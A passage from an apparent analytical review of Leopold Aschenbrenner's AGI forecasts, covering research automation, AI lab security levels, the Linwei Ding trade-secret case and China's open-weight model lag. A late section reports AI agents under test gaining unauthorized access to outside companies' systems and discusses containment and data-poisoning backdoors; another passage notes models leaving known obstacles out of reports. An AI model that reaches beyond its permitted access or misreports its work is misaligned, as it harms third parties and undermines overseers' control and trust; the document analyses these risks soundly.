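Aschenbrenner also argues that even if the process fizzles out, a huge one-time increase in research effort could first produce several OOMs of progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* starts from a similar premise, that soon after AI can automate its own research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are people doing the work now. It focuses on software, where progress could be especially fast because better architectures, training methods and data need no new factories. The size of a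 one-time gain depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, and nobody has measured that for automated researchers, which don't exist yet.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that even millions of automated researchers might lack the data they need to train a better successor. Aschenbrenner discusses a shortage of data in chapter I but leaves it out of chapter II's list of bottlenecks.

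### The Lawfare objections, two years on

Kannegieter argued in August 2024 that the prediction of AGI by 2027 rested on several poorly supported assumptions. He mainly objected that language models can't reason about anything new. He cited ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%, and noted that GPT-4 got fewer than 10% of sums right once the numbers had five digits.

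That evidence is now out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzles, verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a much newer and harder version, the best score rose from under 1% in March to 62.7% in September. The forecast depends on what models can accomplish, even if critics still doubt that they reason as people do.

Kannegieter also warned that an AI researcher that invented even a few results, and then built on them, would soon be useless. He noted that Aschenbrenner mentions "hallucination" only once in 165 pages. Models have become much more reliable since then. Anthropic puts Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks at 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another Claude judged the results. Misleading reports remain a concern, because OpenAI's newest models more often leave out known obstacles.

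His points about data have held up best. A talk that Aschenbrenner himself cites warns that most tasks lack the clear win or loss that let AlphaGo learn Go. Kannegieter added that most expertise was never written down, and that some experts can't explain how they do their work. Both points apply to research judgment. They also fit the pattern since 2024, in which models improved fastest on tasks that a program could score and did worst when Kirgis and colleagues asked experts whether they accepted the models' findings.

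He also cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that work like their own would be automated by 2060. That date looks far too late, given that a quarter of one laboratory's research is already at AL4.

### What other forecasters mean by AGI

Current forecasts for AGI differ by more than 20 years, partly because they ask about different things.

| Source | What has to exist | Date |
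|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | A system that fully does an AI researcher's work | 2027 |
| OpenAI's target | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | A system that passes a set of tests, including a Turing test and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | A system that passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
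| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

The dates from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, come from a July 2026 copy of its question list. The site's harder question requires robotics, which Aschenbrenner excludes, so that question could stay open for years even if a system automates AI research in 2027.

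The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median forecast for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, which the median panelist gave an 80% chance. The survey's definition of AGI is stricter than Aschenbrenner's in one way, because AI doesn't qualify if it trails the best tenth of people in even one occupation. But anyone who expected automated researchers in 2027, followed by an intelligence explosion, would also expect AI to master the other desk jobs by the early 2030s. The 2050 median therefore reflects disagreement with him as well as a different definition.

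The AI Futures Project is closest to Aschenbrenner's thinking. Its scenario *AI 2027* also has AI speed up its own development until it surpasses people. Zvi says METR's finding is several months ahead of that scenario and that a naive extrapolation leads to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year. The extrapolation is naive because it extends the trend through tasks that people have so far kept for themselves.

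### What would count on 31 December 2027

Aschenbrenner will have been right if, by that date, a laboratory can give an AI system a researcher's whole job for months at a time. The system would have to choose the questions, run the experiments and decide which results to trust, and the laboratory's progress wouldn't slow if its human researchers left. It would be convincing evidence if outside raters placed nearly all of a laboratory's research at AL5, or if someone repeated the study by Kirgis and colleagues with many more questions and found that experts accept the agents' results about as often as those of human colleagues.

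The forecast would be hardest to grade if AI led nearly all of a laboratory's work but people still supervised it, which is quite likely. If the share of work that Claude leads follows an S-curve through 1% in February and 26% in August, it will pass 90% in early 2027 and 99% by the middle of that year. Two data points are too few to fit a curve reliably, but they show that AL4 could be nearly universal well before the deadline while AL5 is still at zero. In that case, the strict forecast would have failed and the slower timetable would be on schedule.

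If the laboratories chose to slow down and hold back a system that could have done the job, the 2027 forecast would still be wrong, but its failure would be weak evidence about how well Aschenbrenner judged the technology.

| Claim | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully does an AI researcher's work by the end of 2027 | Pending; unlikely on the public evidence | Outside raters find most of a laboratory's research at AL5 |
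| AI speeds up the work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026/27 | Vindicated at Anthropic, if METR's central estimate holds | A fuller analysis puts AI's own contribution well below 1.5 |
| AI automates over 90% of research and triples the pace in 2027/28 | Pending; on trend at Anthropic | The share that AI leads levels off, or the pace stops rising |
| Chips in 2027 can run the equivalent of 100 million researchers | Pending; the chips exist, but agents do too little work per token | Agents match a person's output at about 6,000 tokens an hour |
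| Automated researchers make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year | Pending; nobody can test it before full automation | A laboratory automates its research and its pace rises less than tenfold |
| An intelligence explosion is under way by 2028/29 | Pending | People still do essential research at the end of 2029 |

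## Security at the AI laboratories

Aschenbrenner writes in chapter IIIb of *Situational Awareness* that the scenario that perhaps most keeps him up at night is China stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher on the eve of an intelligence explosion and starting one of its own. The chapter makes five claims:

1. The leading laboratories protected their secrets in 2024 about as well as an ordinary startup does.
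2. They would leak the key breakthroughs behind AGI to the Chinese state within 12 to 24 months, which means by June 2026.
3. Their model weights would not be safe even from North Korea by the time they built AGI.
4. They could keep out the best state attackers only with the government's help.
5. Security is also the first line of defense against an AI system that its developers can't control.

In 2024, Aschenbrenner worried less about the theft of model weights than of algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that laboratories use to build better models. He thought that a thief would gain little from GPT-4, but that the laboratories were already inventing the methods that would lead to AGI. He estimated that keeping those methods secret could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. The lower figure equals a two-year lead at his estimated rate of algorithmic progress,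 half an order of magnitude a year.

### What each security level has to withstand

The usual scale for security at AI laboratories comes from RAND, an American research organization. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which Aschenbrenner calls the best public resource on the subject, draws on interviews with 32 experts and defines five security levels, each by the attackers it should stop.

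| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
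| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A company can reach SL2 mostly by applying well-known good practice everywhere. At SL3 it has to assume that the attacker may already be inside, so it lets few people work with the weights, and only through software that makes the weights hard to copy. At SL4 it isolates the machines that store the weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave them. This limit is effective because a frontier model takes up terabytes. At one megabyte per second, copying two terabytes would take 23 days.

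Algorithmic secrets don't have that protection, because many of them are short. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues extended RAND's levels to cover these secrets. Experts at their workshop said that someone could give away an idea as important as the transformer in a phone call or a chat at a party. The paper lists 44 methods of attack, including six that weren't needed in the framework for weights, such as learning secrets from former employees or reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Even an amateur could use several of the 44, because they depend more on the victim's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

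Their main remedy is compartmentalization, where each person learns only what their work requires. Aschenbrenner proposed the same thing. He thought thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, but perhaps only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. He pointed to trading firms such as Jane Street, which keep their methods private even though an employee could reveal them in an hour's conversation.

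A stolen method can be worth more than a stolen model because the thief can use it in every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that the thief still needs chips, data and skilled engineers, and that some secrets give an advantage for only a few weeks before someone else has the same idea.

### Where the laboratories stand

Aschenbrenner's best evidence for the first claim came from Google DeepMind, which perhaps had the best security in the industry. DeepMind had published its own scale of security levels from 0 to 4. He says these correspond to RAND's five and that DeepMind admitted to being at level 0. That would be SL1, which is about where RAND assumes an average technology company to be.

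People who worked on the problem gave higher estimates. Jeffrey Ladish was on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research. In his February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), he guessed that most laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. He said Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people.

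Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, made a similar estimate 15 months later. She thought most laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 50 people from laboratories, data-center operators, chip companies and government who are planning how to reach the top level.

If these estimates are right, Aschenbrenner exaggerated when he wrote that laboratories could barely keep out "scriptkiddies", amateurs who run hacking tools written by others. But both are informal estimates, not audits. They also mostly concern weights, which a laboratory can protect much better than its secrets.

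Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 security measures in May 2025 to stop criminal groups and most other attackers from stealing model weights. The company has been fairly open that the measures didn't cover state programs that target it specifically, or the most sophisticated insiders.

That exclusion bears on the third claim. Aschenbrenner put the defense needed against North Korea at level 3 on DeepMind's scale, which is SL4. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, enough in theory for 40 to 80 of the $10 million operations that SL4 has to withstand. A laboratory at SL3 would not be safe if a country with that budget concentrated on it. One or two laboratories could plausibly reach SL4 before AGI, especially if AGI arrives later than 2027. Aschenbrenner's claim would then be wrong about them, though a thief would need to steal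 good enough weights from only one laboratory.

SL5 is further off. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that on the default path the laboratories will probably not reach it before AI can automate AI research. In May 2025 Thiergart hoped to give American laboratories the option of SL5 within three years, and the group wants them to be able to activate it three to six months after deciding to. If both plans succeed and a laboratory decides as soon as it has the option, it will reach SL5 between August and November 2028, 8 to 11 months after Aschenbrenner's date for AGI. Ladish, citing RAND, warned that the research alone might take five years, until early 2029.

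### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The best-documented theft happened at Google. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined as a software engineer in 2019, copied confidential files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, he took more than 2,000 pages between about May 2022 and April 2023. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

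The pages described the technology in Google's AI data centers, including custom chips, network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that one of Zhisuan's documents said the company only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's badge at Google's office while Ding was in China, to make it seem that he was at work.

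A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts on 20 August. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew, while he was copying files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Prosecutors had relied partly on Ding's application to a government talent program in Shanghai, but he applied in late 2023, months after he copied the files.

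The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, calling the theft a "systematic, brazen effort". NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too lenient. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts.

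In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, a startup program that had given it seed money, and three firms linked to that program. The Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as denying that the country's progress in AI has anything to do with stolen secrets. The sanctions show what the US government believes, but it could impose them without meeting the standard of proof that prosecutors failed to meet on the espionage counts.

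The case is good evidence that a large, experienced company could miss a simple theft for more than a year. Aschenbrenner made that point in 2024, and added that Ding got caught only because he did other foolish things, such as promoting his startup.

The Ding case is poor evidence for Aschenbrenner's forecast about leaks. Ding finished copying the material more than a year before the essays appeared. He took plans for building AI supercomputers, while the forecast concerned methods for training models, such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data. So far, no court has found that Ding acted for the Chinese state.

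### Other intrusions and leaks

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into an OpenAI online forum in early 2023, where employees discussed their work, and had taken details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no connection to a foreign government, which the public cannot verify.

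This was closer than the Ding case to the leak Aschenbrenner feared, because people write down half-finished ideas on a staff forum. But it fell outside his forecast period, and he already knew about it when he wrote the essays. His security memo to OpenAI's board had warned that the company was not doing enough to stop Chinese theft.

Model weights have also leaked. RAND counted at least one permanent leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, which confirmed its leak in January 2024. Anyone could download both models from the open internet, so no government had to steal them. Distillation doesn't require a break-in either, because a developer can get another model's outputs by using the product.

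### Why silence proves little

Aschenbrenner predicted, without hedging, that by June 2026 "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP". The lack of a scandal does not show that he was wrong, because successful spying can go undetected.

Suppose someone gave the forecast a 70% chance in 2024, and thought that a leak, if it happened, had a 10% chance of becoming public by now. If no leak became public, the estimate should fall only to

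0.7 × 0.9 ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3) ≈ 68%

I made up the 70% and 10% figures, but there is some evidence that the chance of disclosure is low. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew about had never become public. Ladish makes the same point, noting that most of the targets the National Security Agency listed in leaked files never appeared in any public report. RAND warns that counting only detected attacks underestimates the danger.

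Thefts and intrusions also take a long time to become public. Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, 22 months after he began copying files. If someone stole a training method in June 2026 and prosecutors took equally long, the public would hear about it in April 2028. The press first reported the intrusion at OpenAI about 15 months after the company told its staff.

The speed at which Chinese laboratories match American advances is limited, indirect evidence of whether they are stealing research. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumed in 2024 that China was already downloading every American laboratory's research each night. If so, Chinese laboratories should have matched each American advance about as fast as their chips allowed, and a long delay would count against his assumption. But matching an advance quickly does not prove theft. DeepSeek's training method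 for reasoning models, which it published seven months after the essays, was the kind of breakthrough that Aschenbrenner wanted to keep from China. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the concept of a reasoning model as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. China therefore had a key breakthrough well before the deadline, and may not have needed to steal anything.

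The wording also makes the prediction hard to grade. Elsewhere in the chapter, Aschenbrenner says the laboratories "may well" supply the breakthroughs if security does not improve, which is less certain and conditional. Grading that version would first require knowing how much security had improved, and the laboratories have good reasons not to publish the details.

An indictment, a declassified intelligence assessment or a laboratory's own incident report could confirm the forecast, but only if it identified an important training method, dated the theft between June 2024 and June 2026, and traced it to the Chinese government. No similar document could refute the forecast, because a laboratory can report only the intrusions it has found. Proof that nothing leaked would have to come from China's own records. The forecast will therefore almost certainly never be disproved, and Aschenbrenner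 deserves no credit for the lack of a refutation.

### Can a company do it alone?

For the fourth claim, Aschenbrenner relies on an unnamed security expert, who estimated that China could probably still steal the weights after an all-out private effort to protect them, if it made the theft its top priority. In the expert's view, only something like a government project could bring China's chances below 10%.

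Aschenbrenner proposes defenses that would be hard for a company to build. Data centers would be cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in sealed rooms, several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the National Security Agency would regularly test the defenses. He wants the same protection for the clusters that serve customers, because a laboratory would be tempted to run its automated researchers there. The government can also vet employees intensively and threaten leakers with prison.

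Other specialists agree that the government has to help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some measures at the two highest levels might be impossible without its help. Thiergart says that SL5, unlike the lower levels, will require industry and government to work together. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach it. These opinions are not fully independent, because Nevo is an author of both RAND reports and the SL5 Task Force uses RAND's scale.

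Cost is part of the reason. Ladish guesses that SL5 would take about a third of a laboratory's budget. A company that spent that much while its rivals didn't would fall behind, so even a company that took the threat seriously would have a reason to wait.

AI companies can need the government's help without needing to become part of it. Thiergart doubts that the government's usual methods would suit them. Security clearances take too long, many essential engineers aren't American citizens, and few of them would move to a data center in the desert. She wants to adapt the government's methods where possible and invent new ones where necessary.

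Governments also lose secrets. Chinese hackers took 22 million personnel records from the US government, and stole designs for the F-35 fighter partly by breaking into less secure contractors. Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's record isn't perfect but argues that nobody else has the experience. He is probably right, but these breaches suggest that a government project would lower the risk of theft by less than he hopes.

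### When the agents are the intruders

Aschenbrenner makes the fifth claim in one sentence of a chapter about foreign spies. He asks how stupid people would feel if a superintelligence escaped because nobody had first built and tested it in an air-gapped cluster, one with no connection to outside networks.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic has disclosed that its models also reached outside organizations' systems during tests. These agents were far weaker than the superintelligence Aschenbrenner imagined, and they intruded on outside organizations rather than the laboratories themselves.

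The incidents support his point about containment, since an agent in a cluster with no outside connection could not have reached another company, whatever its goal. They are weaker evidence that the agents were trying to escape, because an agent can cross a boundary by pursuing its assigned task too single-mindedly. For an agent, getting into another company's network is also much easier than copying terabytes of its own weights out of a laboratory.

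Thiergart argues that laboratories should treat their models as a new kind of insider threat. Aschenbrenner's proposals for isolated networks, limits on outgoing data and approval by several people would have helped, because they work against AI agents as well as spies. Background checks and the threat of prison, two of his main reasons for involving the government, do not work on AI systems. A laboratory that applied his advice only to the threat from China could still have had the incidents of 2026.

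Foreign spies could also use a model against its owner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an attacker could tamper with training data so that a model later leaks secrets, and that an internal coding assistant could show employees material they aren't supposed to see. Thiergart considers sabotage a reason to keep improving security even if China catches up, since a rival with equally good models would still gain by damaging American ones. She thinks that no containment could hold a superintelligence indefinitely but that strong containment would allow time to find something better.

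### What secrecy costs

Aschenbrenner argues that these measures would be worthwhile even if they slowed research, because a country that keeps its secrets and works at 90% of its former speed is better off than one that works at full speed and loses them all. He adds that the laboratories will have to tighten security eventually, and that a gradual change would disrupt their work less than a sudden one just before superintelligence arrives.

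The 90% comparison assumes that the laboratories now leak everything and would then leak nothing. More generally, suppose they now keep a share k of their advantage, and strict security would raise this to K but slow research by a fraction c. The measures are worth it if

(1 − c) × K > k

Suppose security raises the share from 50% to 70%. If the measures slow research by 10%, the left side is 0.63 and they are worthwhile. If they slow it by 40%, the left side is 0.42 and they are not. Aschenbrenner gives no evidence for the 10% figure. Thiergart expects the extreme compartmentalization typical of government programs to reduce productivity far too much, though she also wants SL5. The dispute is therefore about how well the security can be designed, which nobody will know until a laboratory tries it.

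Strict security could hurt safety research more than other work. Much of that research involves testing the newest models in unusual ways, which requires many people to have wide access to them. Fewer researchers would get that access, they would wait longer for approval, and they might not be able to take their data out of the building.

Aschenbrenner argues that security helps safety by protecting America's lead. He says a laboratory could spend an extra six months on safety in the middle of an intelligence explosion if the lead were one or two years, but not if it were one or two months. The argument is strong if the laboratory would use its lead that way, but he offers no mechanism to make it do so.

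Aschenbrenner's favorite example is from the 1940s, when the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly in early 1941 and had no published result to compare with his own. The German project turned to heavy water, a choice that Aschenbrenner says doomed it.

The example also shows a drawback of secrecy, because Bothe's mistake went uncorrected when no outsider could check it. A laboratory that hides its methods likewise keeps outsiders from correcting its mistakes, including mistakes about safety. Anthropic, for example, recently redacted part of METR's analysis.

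Secrecy can also concentrate power. If only a few dozen people understand the most capable AI system in the world, hardly anyone else can tell what they are using it for. Aschenbrenner replies in chapter IV that somebody will hold this power anyway, and a government with courts and elections is a safer owner than a company's chief executive. But courts and voters can control only what they know about, so the strict secrecy he recommends would weaken the safeguards he relies on.

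### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratories had ordinary startup security in 2024 | Not checkable; informal estimates put most of them a level or two higher | An outside audit from that period |
| Key breakthroughs leak to the Chinese state by June 2026 | Not checkable | An official account that names the method, the date and the Chinese agency |
| Weights are not safe from North Korea when AGI arrives | Pending; on trend | Independent testers place the leading laboratories at SL4 before then |
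| Protection from top state attackers needs government help | Not checkable yet; specialists agree about help but not about a takeover | A laboratory reaches SL5 alone and withstands the government's best hackers |
| Security is the first defense against AI systems that developers can't control | Vindicated as a warning; he did not forecast the incidents | Agents get out of a cluster that has no outside connection |

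## China and open-weight models

Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American labs, and they release many of their best models with open weights. Aschenbrenner expected a much larger gap unless the American labs' secrets leaked. In the security chapter of Situational Awareness, he wrote that "a few American labs will be way ahead", with an advantage equivalent to 10 to 100 times the compute or more.

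Aschenbrenner also thought secrecy would hurt open-weight models. He argued that their developers had kept up because everyone published their methods, and predicted that open source would have "a much harder time competing" now that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing. A footnote in *IV. The Project* adds that open models would remain useful but "lag a couple years behind".

The chapter of Situational Awareness on international competition argued that China could nevertheless stay in the race by stealing the algorithms and building power plants and chips on a huge scale. Aschenbrenner thought the Chinese government would likely have "launched a formidable AGI effort" by 2027 or 2028.

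In 2024, Aschenbrenner ranked the best Chinese models alongside those of second-tier American labs, and noted that one, Yi-34B, had almost the same design as Meta's open Llama 2. Chinese companies have since taken the lead in open models, and their open models are about as good as their closed ones. In April 2026, Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored slightly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than Alibaba's proprietary Qwen 3.6 Max. How far open models lag behind the frontier is therefore also a reasonable measure of how far China lags.

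### How far behind the open models are

Researchers usually measure the lag in time:

lag = release date of the open model − date when a closed model first scored as high

Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The best closed model that week, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.4.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months, or 7 points on the index. Its next estimate, in May 2026, was four months, or 8 points, for the period since January. The point figures can't be compared directly because Epoch AI has revised the scale since the earlier estimate. It described the 7 points as similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which are less than 3 points apart on the newer scale.

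In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as American models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched an American model released five months before it.

AISI also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier of hacking ability even when Anthropic released it.

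AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a wider range of abilities and found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a lag of only 3.4 months for the same model on another combined scale, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The newest estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its research on the subject.

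| Source | What it tests | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking | Released January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Combined index | Leading models, on average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Combined index | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Combined index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
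| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | Leading models | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The table shows no clear trend in the gap. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed, while the average gap on Epoch AI's combined index rose slightly. But every estimate is well under a year, and Aschenbrenner expected about two years.

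### What the lag leaves out

A lag in months measures how long an open model took to reach a level that closed models had already passed, so it leaves out any progress closed models have made since. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model from March, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already reached 60. Nobody can calculate the lag at 60 until an open model reaches that score.

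Closed models' hacking ability jumped unusually far in April 2026. AISI says that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the biggest gains it has ever seen. The closed models it matched with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro predate that jump, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump equally fast. In a later joint test with CAISI, AISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had overtaken GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking, according to The Decoder.

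Public benchmarks may also overstate how good open models are, since developers can train for tests they have seen. In one comparison, the gap was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Hosting may explain some of that difference. To keep the questions secret, testers often use Chinese models through outside companies, which may run them less well than the developers do.

The lag also leaves out models that the laboratories use but haven't released. METR's study of Anthropic found the clearest acceleration among unreleased models, so the true lead is probably larger than comparisons of public models show.

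The Chinese models are cheaper, however. At list prices, one of AISI's longest network attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A user could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Claude run, which may make up for its older level of ability.

The lag is roughly how long defenders have before a dangerous ability becomes available to everyone. Aschenbrenner worried that rogue states would get powerful models by stealing the weights, but they can simply download open models. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop software exploits, and people who run a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards anyway. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for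 roughly $1,000 each.

### Why the lead is months and not years

Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would be far ahead of China unless their secrets leaked. Their public models are not far ahead of China's. If his reasoning is right, the secrets must have leaked. But no public evidence can confirm or rule out a leak, so the lack of a large lead is just as consistent with his reasoning being wrong.

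He also expected the leak to happen. He wrote that on the course he saw in 2024, China would steal the key methods and "match US capabilities". Near-parity is therefore close to his default prediction, even though it contradicts what he wrote about open models. Edison marks the claim "open source fades; proprietary algorithms create a durable US moat" as a clear miss, but the claim combines an unconditional forecast about open models with a conditional one about the moat. Only the forecast about open models can be graded from the lag alone.

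It helps to put the lag in the units he used. On his trends, effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, so

advantage = 10^(lag in years)

A two-year lag is equivalent to a 100-fold difference in compute, while a lag of four to seven months is equivalent to a 2- to 4-fold difference. That smaller difference includes all of America's advantages, including its larger supply of chips, so its secrets are unlikely to be worth 10 to 100 times the compute.

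Comparing individual models supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150.0 and took about 11 times as much compute, though Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative. If OpenAI had methods equivalent to having ten times the compute, it should have needed less compute than Moonshot for a similar result. General progress over those months explains part of the difference, and the estimate for Kimi K2.5 wouldn't include the compute used for any other model it learned from.

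There are four plausible explanations for how Chinese companies kept up, and they can all be partly true.

DeepSeek may not have needed leaked secrets to train its reasoning models. *DeepSeekMath* described the core of the training algorithm in February 2024, before OpenAI previewed o1 and before Aschenbrenner published his essays. DeepSeek published its method for training reasoning models four months after the o1 preview, which left enough time for someone to pass on a stolen idea. Someone could have told DeepSeek that the method would work at a larger scale, but OpenAI's launch of o1 showed that publicly.

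OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training its models on the outputs of OpenAI's, and Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of collecting millions of Claude's responses. DeepSeek's researchers denied OpenAI's accusation during peer review of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. They said R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though the web pages used to train its base model would have contained some AI-written text.

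DeepSeek's published method supports part of that defense, because its first experimental model learned to reason without any worked examples. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, so there was little of it to copy. But the base model could still have learned from the outputs of American models, and the later models of the companies that Anthropic accused could have learned from Claude in ways that R1 did not.

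Distillation would produce a lag similar to the one in the table. A company can't copy a model before its release, and then needs time to collect answers and train on them, so it would always stay a few months behind. The distilled model should also do worst where the original refuses to answer. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails by so much on exploits, and American models do refuse many such requests. Distilled models are probably also weak at long tasks, because there are fewer complete examples to learn from.

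**Chinese researchers have made advances of their own.** Edison cites Epoch AI's view that two parts of DeepSeek's design were real advances: a more compact way to store what the model has read, and a way to divide the model into many small specialist parts. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that China didn't seem to have driven any of the recent key breakthroughs, which was a fair description of the previous few years but didn't hold for the next two.

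Secret methods have given laboratories less of an advantage than Aschenbrenner expected. He predicted that laboratories would diverge once they stopped publishing. In Epoch AI's spring 2026 table, the best public models of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of one another, even though the companies hide their methods from each other. Employees take ideas with them when they move between these companies, so the similar scores are partly evidence of leaks within California. They still suggest that a method rarely stays exclusive for long.

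The most likely account combines the last three explanations. Competitors learn from a new product what is possible, their skilled researchers work out how to do it, and copying the product's outputs saves them time and money. Theft may also have helped, but the public evidence can be explained without it.

Aschenbrenner's security measures would do little against distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, because companies sell those answers to the public. Edison argues that cheap distillation strengthens the case against a lasting advantage, because locking down the laboratories "buys time, not denial" if a near-frontier model can be downloaded months later. A commenter objected that open models are still too far behind to make an arms race less urgent.

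Both could be right, because a few months might matter enormously during an intelligence explosion and very little before one. The measured lag is much closer to the two-month lead that Aschenbrenner thought would leave no time for safety work than to the two-year lead he wanted.

The laboratories may soon provide a test of how much distillation has helped open models keep up. If they keep their best models from the public, competitors will have fewer outputs to copy. If the lag then grew to a year or more, that would suggest that distillation had done much to keep it short. Edison would reopen the verdict if open models fell more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row because of export controls or the cost of compute.

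### Chips, electricity and export controls

Aschenbrenner argued that China could make good enough AI chips without the newest factories. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC already made chips on a 7-nanometer process, the same generation as Nvidia's A100. Huawei's Ascend 910B, built on that process, cost about $17,000 and performed like an A100. By his figures, an Nvidia H100 had three times the performance for $20,000 to $25,000, so the same amount of computing cost 2 to 2.5 times as much on the Chinese chip.

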